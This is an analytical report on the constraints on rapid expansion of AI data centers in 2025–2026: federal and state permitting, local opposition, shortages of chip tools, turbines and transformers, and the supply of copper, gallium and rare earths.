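The federal government has tried to speed up approvals since 2025. In May of that year the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer to agencies about how much an environmental review must cover. In July President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data center projects of more than 100 megawatts. Both matter most for projects on federal land or with other federal involvement, and neither changes a county's zoning rules.

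Changes to the grid rules affect more projects. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, to consider new rules for connecting large customers, as the Troutman Energy Report explains. FERC acted region by region:

- In December 2025 it ordered the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centers next to power plants. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* lists a new "non-firm" service among the changes. A customer who chooses it accepts that the grid may not always be able to deliver power.
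- In January 2026 it accepted rules from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, for connecting large customers and the new power plants that will serve them, according to Climate Solutions Law.
- In June 2026 it told six regional grid operators to reform their procedures or justify them. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* gives August 17 as the deadline for their replies.

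FERC issued separate orders for six regions rather than one national rule. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) says that separate orders have worked well in the past and carry less risk of lawsuits. But the June orders don't cover utilities outside the six regions, and most of Texas is outside FERC's control. It is too early to tell whether the reforms have shortened waits, because the grid operators still have to put the new procedures into practice.

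Software may help more quickly. In a 2025 letter, David Rosner, then FERC's chairman, described a trial in which software repeated a grid study in 10 days, with largely similar results. The original study had taken the Midwest's grid operator nearly two years. The software was specialized automation, not a chatbot, and engineers had already collected the data for the study. Even so, the trial is good evidence that machines can do much of the slow technical work.

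How much software helps depends on whether staff work delays each case or limits how many cases an office can handle. If staff work takes up 40 percent of a two-year approval, and notice periods, hearings and site surveys take up the rest, software that did the staff work instantly would save less than ten months. But if staff time limits the number of cases, software that halves the hours per case doubles that limit. Some of that gain could disappear if AI also makes it easier to write applications, objections and lawsuits, and a county board can still vote against a project.

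### Local opposition

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties have paused or banned data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The United States has almost 39,000 such local governments, so these are little more than 1 percent. But they include Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers and voted in September 2026 to pause new applications.

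Voters have been even less welcoming. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several towns there banned all data centers, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

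In the year to November 13, voters limited data centers in 46 of 47 measures, as McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Opponents often put such measures on the ballot, so the places that voted are not a random sample. But in an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centers, so the opposition extends beyond those places.

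Some measures require each project to win a future vote. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must now approve any development that costs more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus. Early planning can't remove the risk that voters will reject a project, although a developer could try to reduce it by offering the town lower taxes or cheaper power.

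Estimates of how much local opposition has held up data centers so far differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly the total for all of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, SemiAnalysis checked individual projects against more than 300 local moratoriums and found that the moratoriums were likely to delay only three. Those three projects total 2.3 gigawatts, out of 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027.

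Data Center Watch counts every kind of local opposition, including opposition to many projects that may have been years from opening. SemiAnalysis counted only moratoriums, which often don't cover a project's site or take effect only after it has its permits. Its finding is good evidence that the bans will barely affect 2027, but much weaker evidence about 2028 and later, because a pause on new applications blocks projects that developers need to file for now. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, also reports that governments are increasingly acting before anyone has proposed a project.

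A moratorium can remain temporary. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that officials should use the time to gather data and work with companies and residents. If a six-month pause produced clear rules on noise, water and electricity bills, later projects might win approval faster, but without such rules the town would probably face the same dispute again.

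### Power without the grid

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site, as xAI did in Memphis, Tennessee. The company started its turbines without permits, and the county health department granted permits for 15 of them in July 2025.

Data centers that generate their own power need an environmental regulator's approval instead of the grid operator's. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers, but developers could still build their own power plants until September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers too, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. New York's order also applies to environmental permits, so developers can't avoid it by installing gas turbines. Solar farms don't need an air permit, but their larger sites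 require the consent of more neighbors.

### Moving to a friendlier state

Texas had been the obvious place to build data centers. In late 2025 Governor Abbott wanted the state to become the "epicenter of AI development", and OpenAI's Abilene site shows how quickly a developer could build there. Less than a year later, with an election approaching and residents angry about the pace of construction, he stopped approvals until ERCOT, the grid operator, and the state's water agency had audited the planned projects. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances or water use risked losing access to the grid altogether.

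Texas's pause on data center permits was shorter and less complete than it sounded. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Governor Abbott ordered the pause (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency, TCEQ, then suspended stormwater approvals for data centers, but its air emissions certifications appeared to continue (Larned 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*). By November 17 the agency was reviewing permits again.

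Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the analysis firm BloombergNEF had estimated the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, far less than the $1.8 billion per gigawatt that Carnegie's model implies for opening three months late, probably because most of these projects were still at an early stage.

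Abbott lost the election anyway. The winner, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). A state that welcomes data centers attracts more of them than its neighbors do, and so gets more of the noise, land use and grid strain that turn voters against data centers. Developers can still move within the United States, since most counties have no ban. But they can't assume a state will stay welcoming for the several years it takes to plan and build a large campus.

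### Building abroad

Carl Shulman and Binder argue that one permissive country would be enough for an industrial explosion. The United Arab Emirates is a good test, because its government wants data centers and can approve them quickly. In May 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners.

The campus still needs American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, those would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the campus's planned power capacity. The United States can issue more licenses, and filling the campus would take about 70 of that size. The location is also a risk. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026)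 argues that events in the Emirates that spring had undercut companies' assumptions about the long-term viability of their plans.

China has the opposite combination. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity, so power and permits are much less likely to hold it back. But the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. China can respond by making its own chips and tools, which would take the Emirates a long time.

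A single permissive country can be enough to secure land and permits. If 50 countries could host a data center and 49 refused, a developer could still build in the last one. For chips, a single country can block an advanced fab, because every such fab needs ASML's machines and the Dutch government can refuse to license their export.

A country with 5 percent of the world's AI data centers would need five years of growth at 0.6 a year to match the present world total. That growth would require many more power lines, construction workers and sites, and residents might start to object. Over a decade or more, one willing country with access to chips could make up for refusals elsewhere. In the next few years, though, the loop depends much more on whether American counties and states keep approving projects, since most of the world's advanced AI computing is already in the United States and developers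 there don't need an export license.

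## Chip tools, memory, turbines and transformers

A country that welcomes data centers still has to buy advanced chips and heavy power equipment from a few manufacturers with long waiting lists. Their output can take years to catch up with demand, even though machines do much of the work in their factories.

### Why factories are slow to expand

Some of these products have very few makers, which depend on specialized suppliers. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Their mirrors come from Zeiss and their lasers from Trumpf, two German companies that ASML can't easily replace. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and they buy the blades for the hottest part of the turbine from a few foundries that also supply jet engine makers. If one of these suppliers can't expand, its customers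 can't increase production by adding assembly lines.

People also have to learn much of the work on the job. Workers wind the coils of large transformers partly by hand, and engineers spend months adjusting a new fab before most of its chips work. AI could shorten this training, but today a company that doubles its staff has many beginners at first.

Manufacturers also worry that demand will collapse. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won (roughly $11 billion) in 2023, after the pandemic boom in electronics ended. GE and Siemens announced nearly 19,000 job cuts in late 2017, mostly in their power businesses, when turbine orders fell sharply.

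Suppose a new turbine factory costs $300 million, takes three years to build, and then earns $60 million a year for as long as demand stays high. (The figures are invented.) The factory breaks even only if demand stays high for at least eight years after the company commits to building it. If customers pay half the cost up front, five and a half years is enough.

When an industry starts growing faster, its equipment suppliers at first have to expand much more than the industry itself. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). A chipmaker with 100 machines that grows by 7 percent a year buys seven new ones. To grow by 21 percent, it has to buy 21, so the toolmaker must triple its output before the chipmaker's output has risen much. After that, the toolmaker can keep up by growing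 21 percent a year.

### How long a fab takes

Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte says a new fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe to get from permits and design to the start of production, Semiconductor Digest reports. One very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gives a similar range of two to three years to build a new fab, plus one to two years to reach full production, according to SemiWiki. TSMC's first Arizona fab fits this estimate, since construction started in 2021 and high-volume production in late 2024.

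These times apply to a manufacturing process that already works. Developing a new process, building the capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years, Wei says in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

TSMC has responded strongly to AI demand. It spent $29.8 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and it has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. Spending has therefore doubled in two years, but capacity will grow by less, because each new generation of chips needs more expensive equipment per wafer. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a fab prints chips.)

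By October 2026 the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It had brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, and planned another fab in southern Taiwan to start production in the first half of 2028. Meanwhile it is converting older production lines to make newer chips, which is faster than building new fabs.

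So high demand has led suppliers to expand, but much of the new supply will arrive four or five years after the AI boom began in 2023. TSMC expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. It checks whether its customers have the money and electricity to use what they order, and has sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and data center construction. 박 reports that demand still exceeded supply after TSMC had taken these limits into account.

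TSMC could probably charge more than it does. It describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", although its gross margin rose from 59.9 percent in 2025 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. When prices stay below what buyers would pay, buyers have to queue, and TSMC decides who gets the chips.

### Lithography machines

EUV machines cost more than $200 million each. In July, ASML (2026) expected to have capacity for about 65 standard machines in 2026. It planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, or about 85 and 110 machines, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026). ASML also makes immersion machines, which print the less detailed layers of a chip. It can make about 130 of these a year and planned the same percentage increases for them.

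These plans were already too small by October. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to add more than 30 percent in 2028, and that some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it planned with its toolmakers well in advance, but in October it described the supply of tools as tight. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) estimated that TSMC might get 38 of the roughly 45 EUV machines it wanted in 2027.

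In 2022, ASML planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but demand weakened and it sold only about half that many in 2025. The earlier preparations may be one reason it can now expand so fast. Output of standard EUV machines should rise by more than 45 percent in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the increases for 2027 and 2028 need no new cleanrooms. Growth after that will probably be slower, because ASML and suppliers such as Zeiss would need new buildings.

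Hsiao also reports that ASML sees room to raise prices, although TSMC has resisted. Even at higher prices, ASML can't make many more machines before 2028, since customers have already booked nearly all of the EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. ASML has sold more upgrades that let existing machines print more wafers per hour, and its revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third.

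ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. Adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would bring the total to 560, growth of 22 to 24 percent a year. That is slow for a loop that might double every year or two, but AI doesn't yet use all the machines, so production of AI chips can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share. AI accelerators, the main chips in AI servers, brought in a little under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and its two most advanced processes in wide use brought in about 60 percent. If accelerators used 30 percent of that advanced capacity, and the total grew by 23 percent a year, their production could double every year for about two and a half years before they used all of it. Phones and laptops would then have to use older chips. After that, the number of wafers for AI could grow only as fast as the total, although better designs could still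 get more computing from each wafer.

### Packaging and memory

A finished AI chip consists of processors and stacks of memory that a packaging plant mounts side by side on a silicon base. In 2023, the main shortage in AI hardware was capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's version of this process. TSMC responded by roughly doubling that capacity in 2024 and planning to double it again in 2025. It also bought and converted a former display-panel factory.

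Demand for CoWoS packaging is still growing by about 80 percent a year, and TSMC is trying to triple its capacity, t.media reports. Tripling would cover less than two years of growth at that rate. But packaging uses less precise machines than chip printing. Other companies can also do some of the work, and Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC will continue to share it with them. Packaging supply was therefore able to respond to high demand within a year or two, even though demand grew again in the meantime.

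AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of ordinary memory chips so that data can reach the processor faster. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so when these companies switch production to HBM, less memory is left for phones and laptops. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise 55 to 60 percent in one quarter.

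The high prices have led to heavy investment. According to StatementDog's summary, ASML expects its sales of memory-related systems to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026. Building a new fab takes much longer than adding equipment to an existing one. Micron started building a fab in Idaho in 2023 and, as of late 2025, expected its first wafers in mid-2027. Memory makers have repeatedly expanded during shortages and then suffered a glut, so this shortage will probably end too, unless their losses in 2023 have made them more cautious.

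### Would chips limit an automated economy?

In the comments on Binder's growth calculation, one reader thought it would be tricky to double advanced chip production every year with current technology, but didn't expect this to prevent rapid growth overall. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the physical capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more fabs at once. The reader answered that it was unclear whether extra spending could expand such a complex industry that quickly, and that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling even if it didn't appear at the first.

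The growth rate in Binder's model makes it possible to check what building more fabs at once would involve. Suppose a fab takes four years from the start of construction to full production and the economy grows at 0.59 a year. Companies would have to start

e^(0.59 × 4) ≈ 10.6

times as much fab capacity each year as they were opening. If they spread their spending evenly over the four years, each fab would tie up about four times as much capital as it would with no wait. If fabs made up 1 percent of the economy's capital without the wait (an invented share), they would need about 4 percent with it, which is affordable.

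Binder is therefore right about an economy that is already growing steadily, which could afford the fabs and would have AI do the engineering work that now takes trained people. But that economy would already have ten times as many fabs under construction as it was opening, and no amount of money could give today's chip industry the same head start. Binder acknowledges this distinction and says the argument is about what an economy organized for growth could do.

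The reader also thought that chips might soon limit AI in practice more than money or energy. TSMC's statements in October support this for 2027. Chips are also a significant expense in the production loop, because servers and networking take up about two-thirds of a data center's budget.

### Gas turbines

In a teaching tool from Stanford, the supply of computing grows only as fast as the slowest of four inputs. By default, chip production grows 45 percent a year and energy only 15 percent, so energy is the bottleneck. But the tool treats the inputs as independent, and newer chips get more computing out of the same power. If computing per watt improved by 30 percent a year, 15 percent more power would run about 50 percent more computing. Power equipment therefore still has to expand, but it can do so more slowly than chip output without becoming the limit.

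Gas turbines have the longest queue. GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 62 gigawatts of turbines at the end of September 2025, up from 55 three months earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). By the end of June 2026 it had 116 gigawatts and expected at least 125 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). The company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026).

The queue grew because production rose much more slowly than orders. In late 2025 GE Vernova planned to raise production to 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 gigawatts by 2028. At 20 gigawatts a year, the 116 gigawatts in the queue would take almost six years to build. Some customers may give up their reservations, though, since a reservation is less binding than a firm order.

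John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra, said in 2025 that a new gas plant cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, compared with $785 for one finished in 2022. Higher prices have persuaded all three large turbine manufacturers to expand, but cautiously. GE Vernova plans to expand by 20 percent between mid-2026 and 2028, while its backlog doubled in one year. After the job cuts of 2017, the company has good reason to accept a long backlog rather than risk idle factories.

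### Transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and a large data center needs several very big ones to connect to the grid. Workers stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, wind copper around it, dry the assembly in an oven, and fill the tank with oil. The work takes a few months, but in mid-2025 the average wait for a large transformer in the United States was 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. In 2021 the typical wait was about 50 weeks.

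Wood Mackenzie also found that prices for large transformers had risen 77 percent since 2019. Manufacturers have responded by announcing new factories. Hitachi Energy, for example, said in 2025 that it would spend $457 million on a Virginia plant that it expected to open in 2028. Manufacturers have therefore taken more than five years to respond to high prices, partly because utilities order many different designs, which prevents factories from repeating the same work.

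Transformers would be a small part of a data center developer's costs. If a gigawatt site needs six large transformers at $8 million each, the total of $48 million is a little over 0.1 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power. A developer could therefore pay five times the normal price to take over another buyer's order. Utilities, which have to justify their costs to regulators, would then wait longer, and some need those transformers to connect data centers.

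Still, the transformer shortage should be easier to end than the one in chip tools. Dozens of companies around the world make large transformers, no single supplier controls the process, and standard designs would let factories work faster. Only one American company makes the special steel that transformers need, but buyers already import both the steel and whole transformers.

### Power without a large turbine

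A developer who can't wait for a turbine has several alternatives. The figures below are rough and mostly date from 2025.

| Power source | Cost per kilowatt | Time from order to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant | $2,000–2,500 | About 5 years for a new turbine reservation |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Several months |
| Solar with batteries, almost constant power | About $11,500 | 18–30 months, including construction |

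Gas engines work like a truck's engine but produce between 2 and 20 megawatts each, so a gigawatt site would need at least 50 of them. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, said it could deliver 50 megawatts within 90 days and planned to double its yearly output to 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That is a quick response to demand, but 2 gigawatts a year is small compared with GE Vernova's output. Gas engines and fuel cells also need a gas pipeline.

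Solar power with batteries needs neither gas nor a large turbine. The energy think tank Ember calculated in 2025 that about 6 kilowatts of panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries could supply a constant kilowatt in Las Vegas for 97 percent of the year. At rough American prices of $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, both installed, the cost is

6 × $1,200 + 17 × $250 = $11,450.

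Supplying a gigawatt with solar power would cost about $9 billion more than with a gas plant. A data center that draws a gigawatt, including cooling, costs about $30 billion by Epoch AI's figures, so solar power would add about 30 percent, before subtracting what the owner saves on gas. Opening a gigawatt data center a year late costs about $5.4 billion by Carnegie's estimate, so solar power would be worth the extra expense if it let the data center open two years earlier. Waiting until 2031 for a turbine could easily cost more than the extra $9 billion.

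Panels and batteries are also much easier to get in large quantities. Supplying 100 gigawatts of constant power this way would take 600 gigawatts of panels and 1,700 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The world's factories can make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels and about 3,000 gigawatt-hours of batteries each year. But most of these factories are in China, and American tariffs raise the price.

This spare capacity exists because Chinese manufacturers were much less cautious than the turbine makers. Polysilicon, the raw material for panels, cost about 300 yuan per kilogram at its peak in 2022. The high price led companies to rush to build new plants, which ended the shortage in about two years. By 2024 the price had fallen below 50 yuan, and many of these companies lost money.

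### Which shortages could come back

Many of the shortages of 2026 come from a sudden increase in growth. Toolmakers and turbine makers had sized their factories for customers who grew slowly, and now need to expand them several times over. Once they have, they only need to grow as fast as their customers. These shortages should end if their customers' growth settles at a steady rate, even a fast one, and return if it speeds up again.

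Packaging, memory and transformers are likely to follow this pattern, because several companies make each of them and can copy factories that already work. Turbines may stay scarce for longer because their makers are cautious. But developers can buy solar panels and batteries instead, which limits how much the shortage can raise the cost of a data center.

Advanced fabs and lithography machines could run short at every doubling. If chip production doubles every two years and a fab takes four years to reach full output, chipmakers have to start building for four times today's production. ASML and its suppliers have to prepare even earlier. Companies that fear a collapse in demand will build less than that, and chips will run short again two years later. Customers could prevent this by paying years in advance, as some already want to do for 2029 and 2030, but they would then bear the loss if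 AI revenue fell short.

Competition could also weaken this limit. Elon Musk is planning a fab in Texas, Terafab, to supply Tesla and SpaceX, and Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, provided that TSMC runs the plant. Another fab would add capacity and might make TSMC less cautious. But it will need the same EUV machines as all the others, and Euronext reports that ASML has already included Terafab in its expansion plans. A second maker of those machines would have to learn in a few years what ASML and its suppliers took decades to learn.

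## Minerals and raw materials

Chips, transformers and power plants all contain metals, and chipmaking also uses up rare gases. These materials can run short because the ground holds too little that is affordable to extract, because companies can't open mines fast enough, or because a country that refines most of the supply stops selling it. Copper is the best material for comparing these limits, because almost everything electrical contains it.

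### How much copper is left

Miners produced about 23 million metric tons of copper in 2025, and the world's reserves are 980 million tons, according to the US Geological Survey data sheet *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The reserves would last 43 years at that rate, but they include only the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, so they grow when prices rise or geologists find more. The Geological Survey estimates that as of 2015, known deposits held 1.5 billion tons and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion.

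Copper ore is getting poorer. In South America, 100 tons of ore contained about 1.3 tons of copper in 2000 and 0.7 tons in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). Binder puts the average grade worldwide at about 2 percent in 1900 and 0.5 percent today.

Grade affects only the first part of the process. A mill grinds the ore and separates out a concentrate, which a smelter turns into metal. The concentrate is equally rich whatever ore it came from, so poor ore makes mining and milling more expensive but not smelting. Binder assumes that the equipment for mining and milling grows in proportion to the rock. If the grade falls from 0.5 percent to *q* percent, each ton of copper needs

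0.5/*q*

times as much equipment. Binder then estimates how far grades would fall as the economy grew and miners used up the better deposits.

| Size of economy | Grade of the ore that miners turn to | Rock per ton of copper | Mining equipment per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 200 tons | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tons | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tons | 2 times |
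| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tons | 3.3 times |

The assumption of proportional cost is a compromise between two studies. Fizaine and Court found that the energy needed to produce a metal rises less than proportionally, because their figures include smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a more than proportional rise for mining and milling alone, because mills have to grind poor ore more finely.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. In ordinary copper ore, the metal sits in separate mineral grains, which mills collect by making them stick to air bubbles in water. This method stops being practical at a grade of about 0.2 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of common rock, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically. The geologist Brian Skinner described this barrier in 1976. Extracting copper from common rock would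 take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ordinary ore.

On the other hand, Binder probably overestimates how much copper a larger economy would have to mine. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. S&P Global counts just over 450 million tons in use, and estimates that recyclers recover only about half of the copper in discarded products. An economy ten times today's size would need more than 7 billion additional tons by Binder's count, which is more than the Geological Survey thinks exists in minable deposits. Using S&P Global's count reduces the requirement to about 4 billion tons, which is within the Survey's estimate.

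This kind of depletion makes copper more expensive but does little to slow growth. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

### How far aluminum can replace it

Aluminum makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so its ore won't run short. It conducts electricity 61 percent as well as copper, so an aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Motors and transformers wound with aluminum are about 30 percent larger and heavier, which is acceptable in most factories.

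S&P Global expects AI data centers to replace little of their copper with aluminum, because thick aluminum cables would block airflow between crowded racks and copper carries heat away from the chips better. But makers of air conditioners, cars and house wiring can use more aluminum, which leaves more copper for data centers and other buyers. The copper industry has traditionally expected these manufacturers to switch when copper costs more than 3.5 to 4 times as much as aluminum.

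Even replacing all the copper in a gigawatt data center and its power supply with aluminum would add little to the loop's need for power. Roughly 33,000 tons of aluminum would replace the 67,000 or so tons of copper. Smelting aluminum takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per ton, so producing that much would use as much electricity as the data center uses in about three weeks.

### Copper for a gigawatt

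The 67,000 tons come from S&P Global's forecasts. An AI training data center outside China contains about 39 tons of copper per megawatt of installed capacity. (Chinese ones contain 47, because their operators install more backup equipment.) S&P Global also expects that in 2040 the power plants and grid lines that serve data centers will take 1 million tons of copper, in a year when 36 gigawatts of data centers open. That is about 28 tons per megawatt. A gigawatt data center and its power supply therefore need

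39,000 + 28,000 = 67,000 tons,

or 0.3 percent of the world's yearly mine output. The power supply figure is the rougher of the two, because some of the new lines will serve data centers that already exist.

The copper inside a one-gigawatt data center costs about $450 million at the December 2025 price of $11,500 a ton. That is 1.2 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power. If the price of copper tripled, the data center would cost 2.4 percent more.

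Total demand for copper matters more than the cost of copper for one site. S&P Global expects the amount used by data centers and their power supply to rise from 1.1 million tons in 2025 to 2.5 million in 2040. But SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data centers to open in the United States in 2027. At 67,000 tons per gigawatt, those would already take 2.5 million tons, or 11 percent of the world's annual mine output.

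S&P Global's figures per megawatt may be too high. Several large copper miners supported the study, although Google did too. SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centers will use only 740,000 tons of copper in 2026, but the two forecasts may not count the same equipment.

New designs also use less copper. *Column*, a Reuters commentary by Home, describes two changes. Optical fiber is replacing copper cables between racks, which could save 4 to 5 tons of copper per megawatt. Nvidia also wants to supply racks at 800 volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and thinner wires. By Nvidia's figures, a wire of the same thickness could carry 157 percent more power, so delivering the same power would take about 60 percent less copper in those wires.

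### How long a mine takes

On average, a copper mine starts producing 17 years after geologists discover the deposit. S&P Global calculated this from 214 mines discovered since 1983. Exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits took 12.2 years, the decision to build took another 2.6, and construction took 2.3. The real average is longer, because the calculation leaves out projects that still have no start date. Lead times have also risen, from about 13 years for mines that opened in the late 2000s to 18 years for those that opened in the early 2020s.

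S&P Global doesn't separate the time spent on permits from the rest of the 12.2 years. In its outline of the American process, the plan of operations takes roughly two to three years, and the environmental review and permit take roughly five to seven. Together, these steps take at least three times as long as building an average mine.

Starting early can't make up for a delay this long. In an economy that grew at 0.59 a year, as in Binder's calculation with construction lags, 17 years would be about 14 doublings. Mining companies would have to explore for

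e^(0.59 × 17) ≈ 23,000

times as much capacity as they were opening. For a deposit that already has its permits, the 2.3 years of construction require a head start of only about four times, which is feasible.

Companies therefore look for extra copper at existing mines, whose expansions make up 48 percent of the new supply in S&P Global's list of projects. Recycling could also grow from 4 million tons a year to 10 million by 2040. About 60 percent of the planned new capacity would be profitable at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a ton, and the price has since been higher, which should make more of it profitable. Even so, S&P Global projects that demand in 2040 will exceed supply by 10 million tons unless companies invest much more. A gap that large would push up prices until some buyers switched to other materials, so it is more likely to make copper expensive than to leave data centers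 unfinished.

Money doesn't always get a mine running, however. A United Nations survey found the Cobre Panama deposit in 1968, but production didn't begin until 2019, after the Canadian company First Quantum bought the concession. In November 2023, after mass protests, Panama's Supreme Court ruled the company's contract unconstitutional. The mine shut down, leaving an $11 billion investment idle.

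### Who refines it

According to Flanagan, China mines 8 percent of the world's copper but refines 48 percent. The United States exports ore and imports refined copper, partly because it has only two smelters that process ore. A new American mine would do little to reduce the country's dependence on imports unless someone also built a smelter. But Chile, Congo, Japan and many other countries also refine copper, so no single government can cut off the supply.

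The supply of gallium and germanium is much more concentrated. Gallium goes into power electronics and the lasers that send data through optical fiber. Germanium goes into the fiber itself, so replacing copper cables with fiber increases the need for a metal with a less secure supply. Both are by-products, gallium mostly of aluminum refining and germanium mostly of zinc. Supply responds slowly to price because no one would open a zinc mine just for its germanium. However, many refineries could add equipment to recover metal they now throw away.

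China produces nearly all of the world's newly extracted gallium. It began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a separate ban on sales to the American military remains in force. Home considers the two metals more likely than copper to be bottlenecks for AI, because technology companies are competing for them with the Pentagon and the European Union.

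Gallium is easier to stockpile because the world produces less than 1,000 tons a year. Even at a hypothetical $2,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost less than $2 billion, about 5 percent of the cost of a gigawatt data center. But buyers have to stockpile it while China is still selling. Some are also paying for new sources. In October 2025, for example, the American and Australian governments agreed to invest in a plant in Western Australia that could supply about a tenth of the world's gallium.

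Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in motors, hard drives and robots. They aren't especially scarce, with reserves of more than 90 million tons and about 390,000 tons mined in 2024. The difficulty is separating them, and China does more than 90 percent of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

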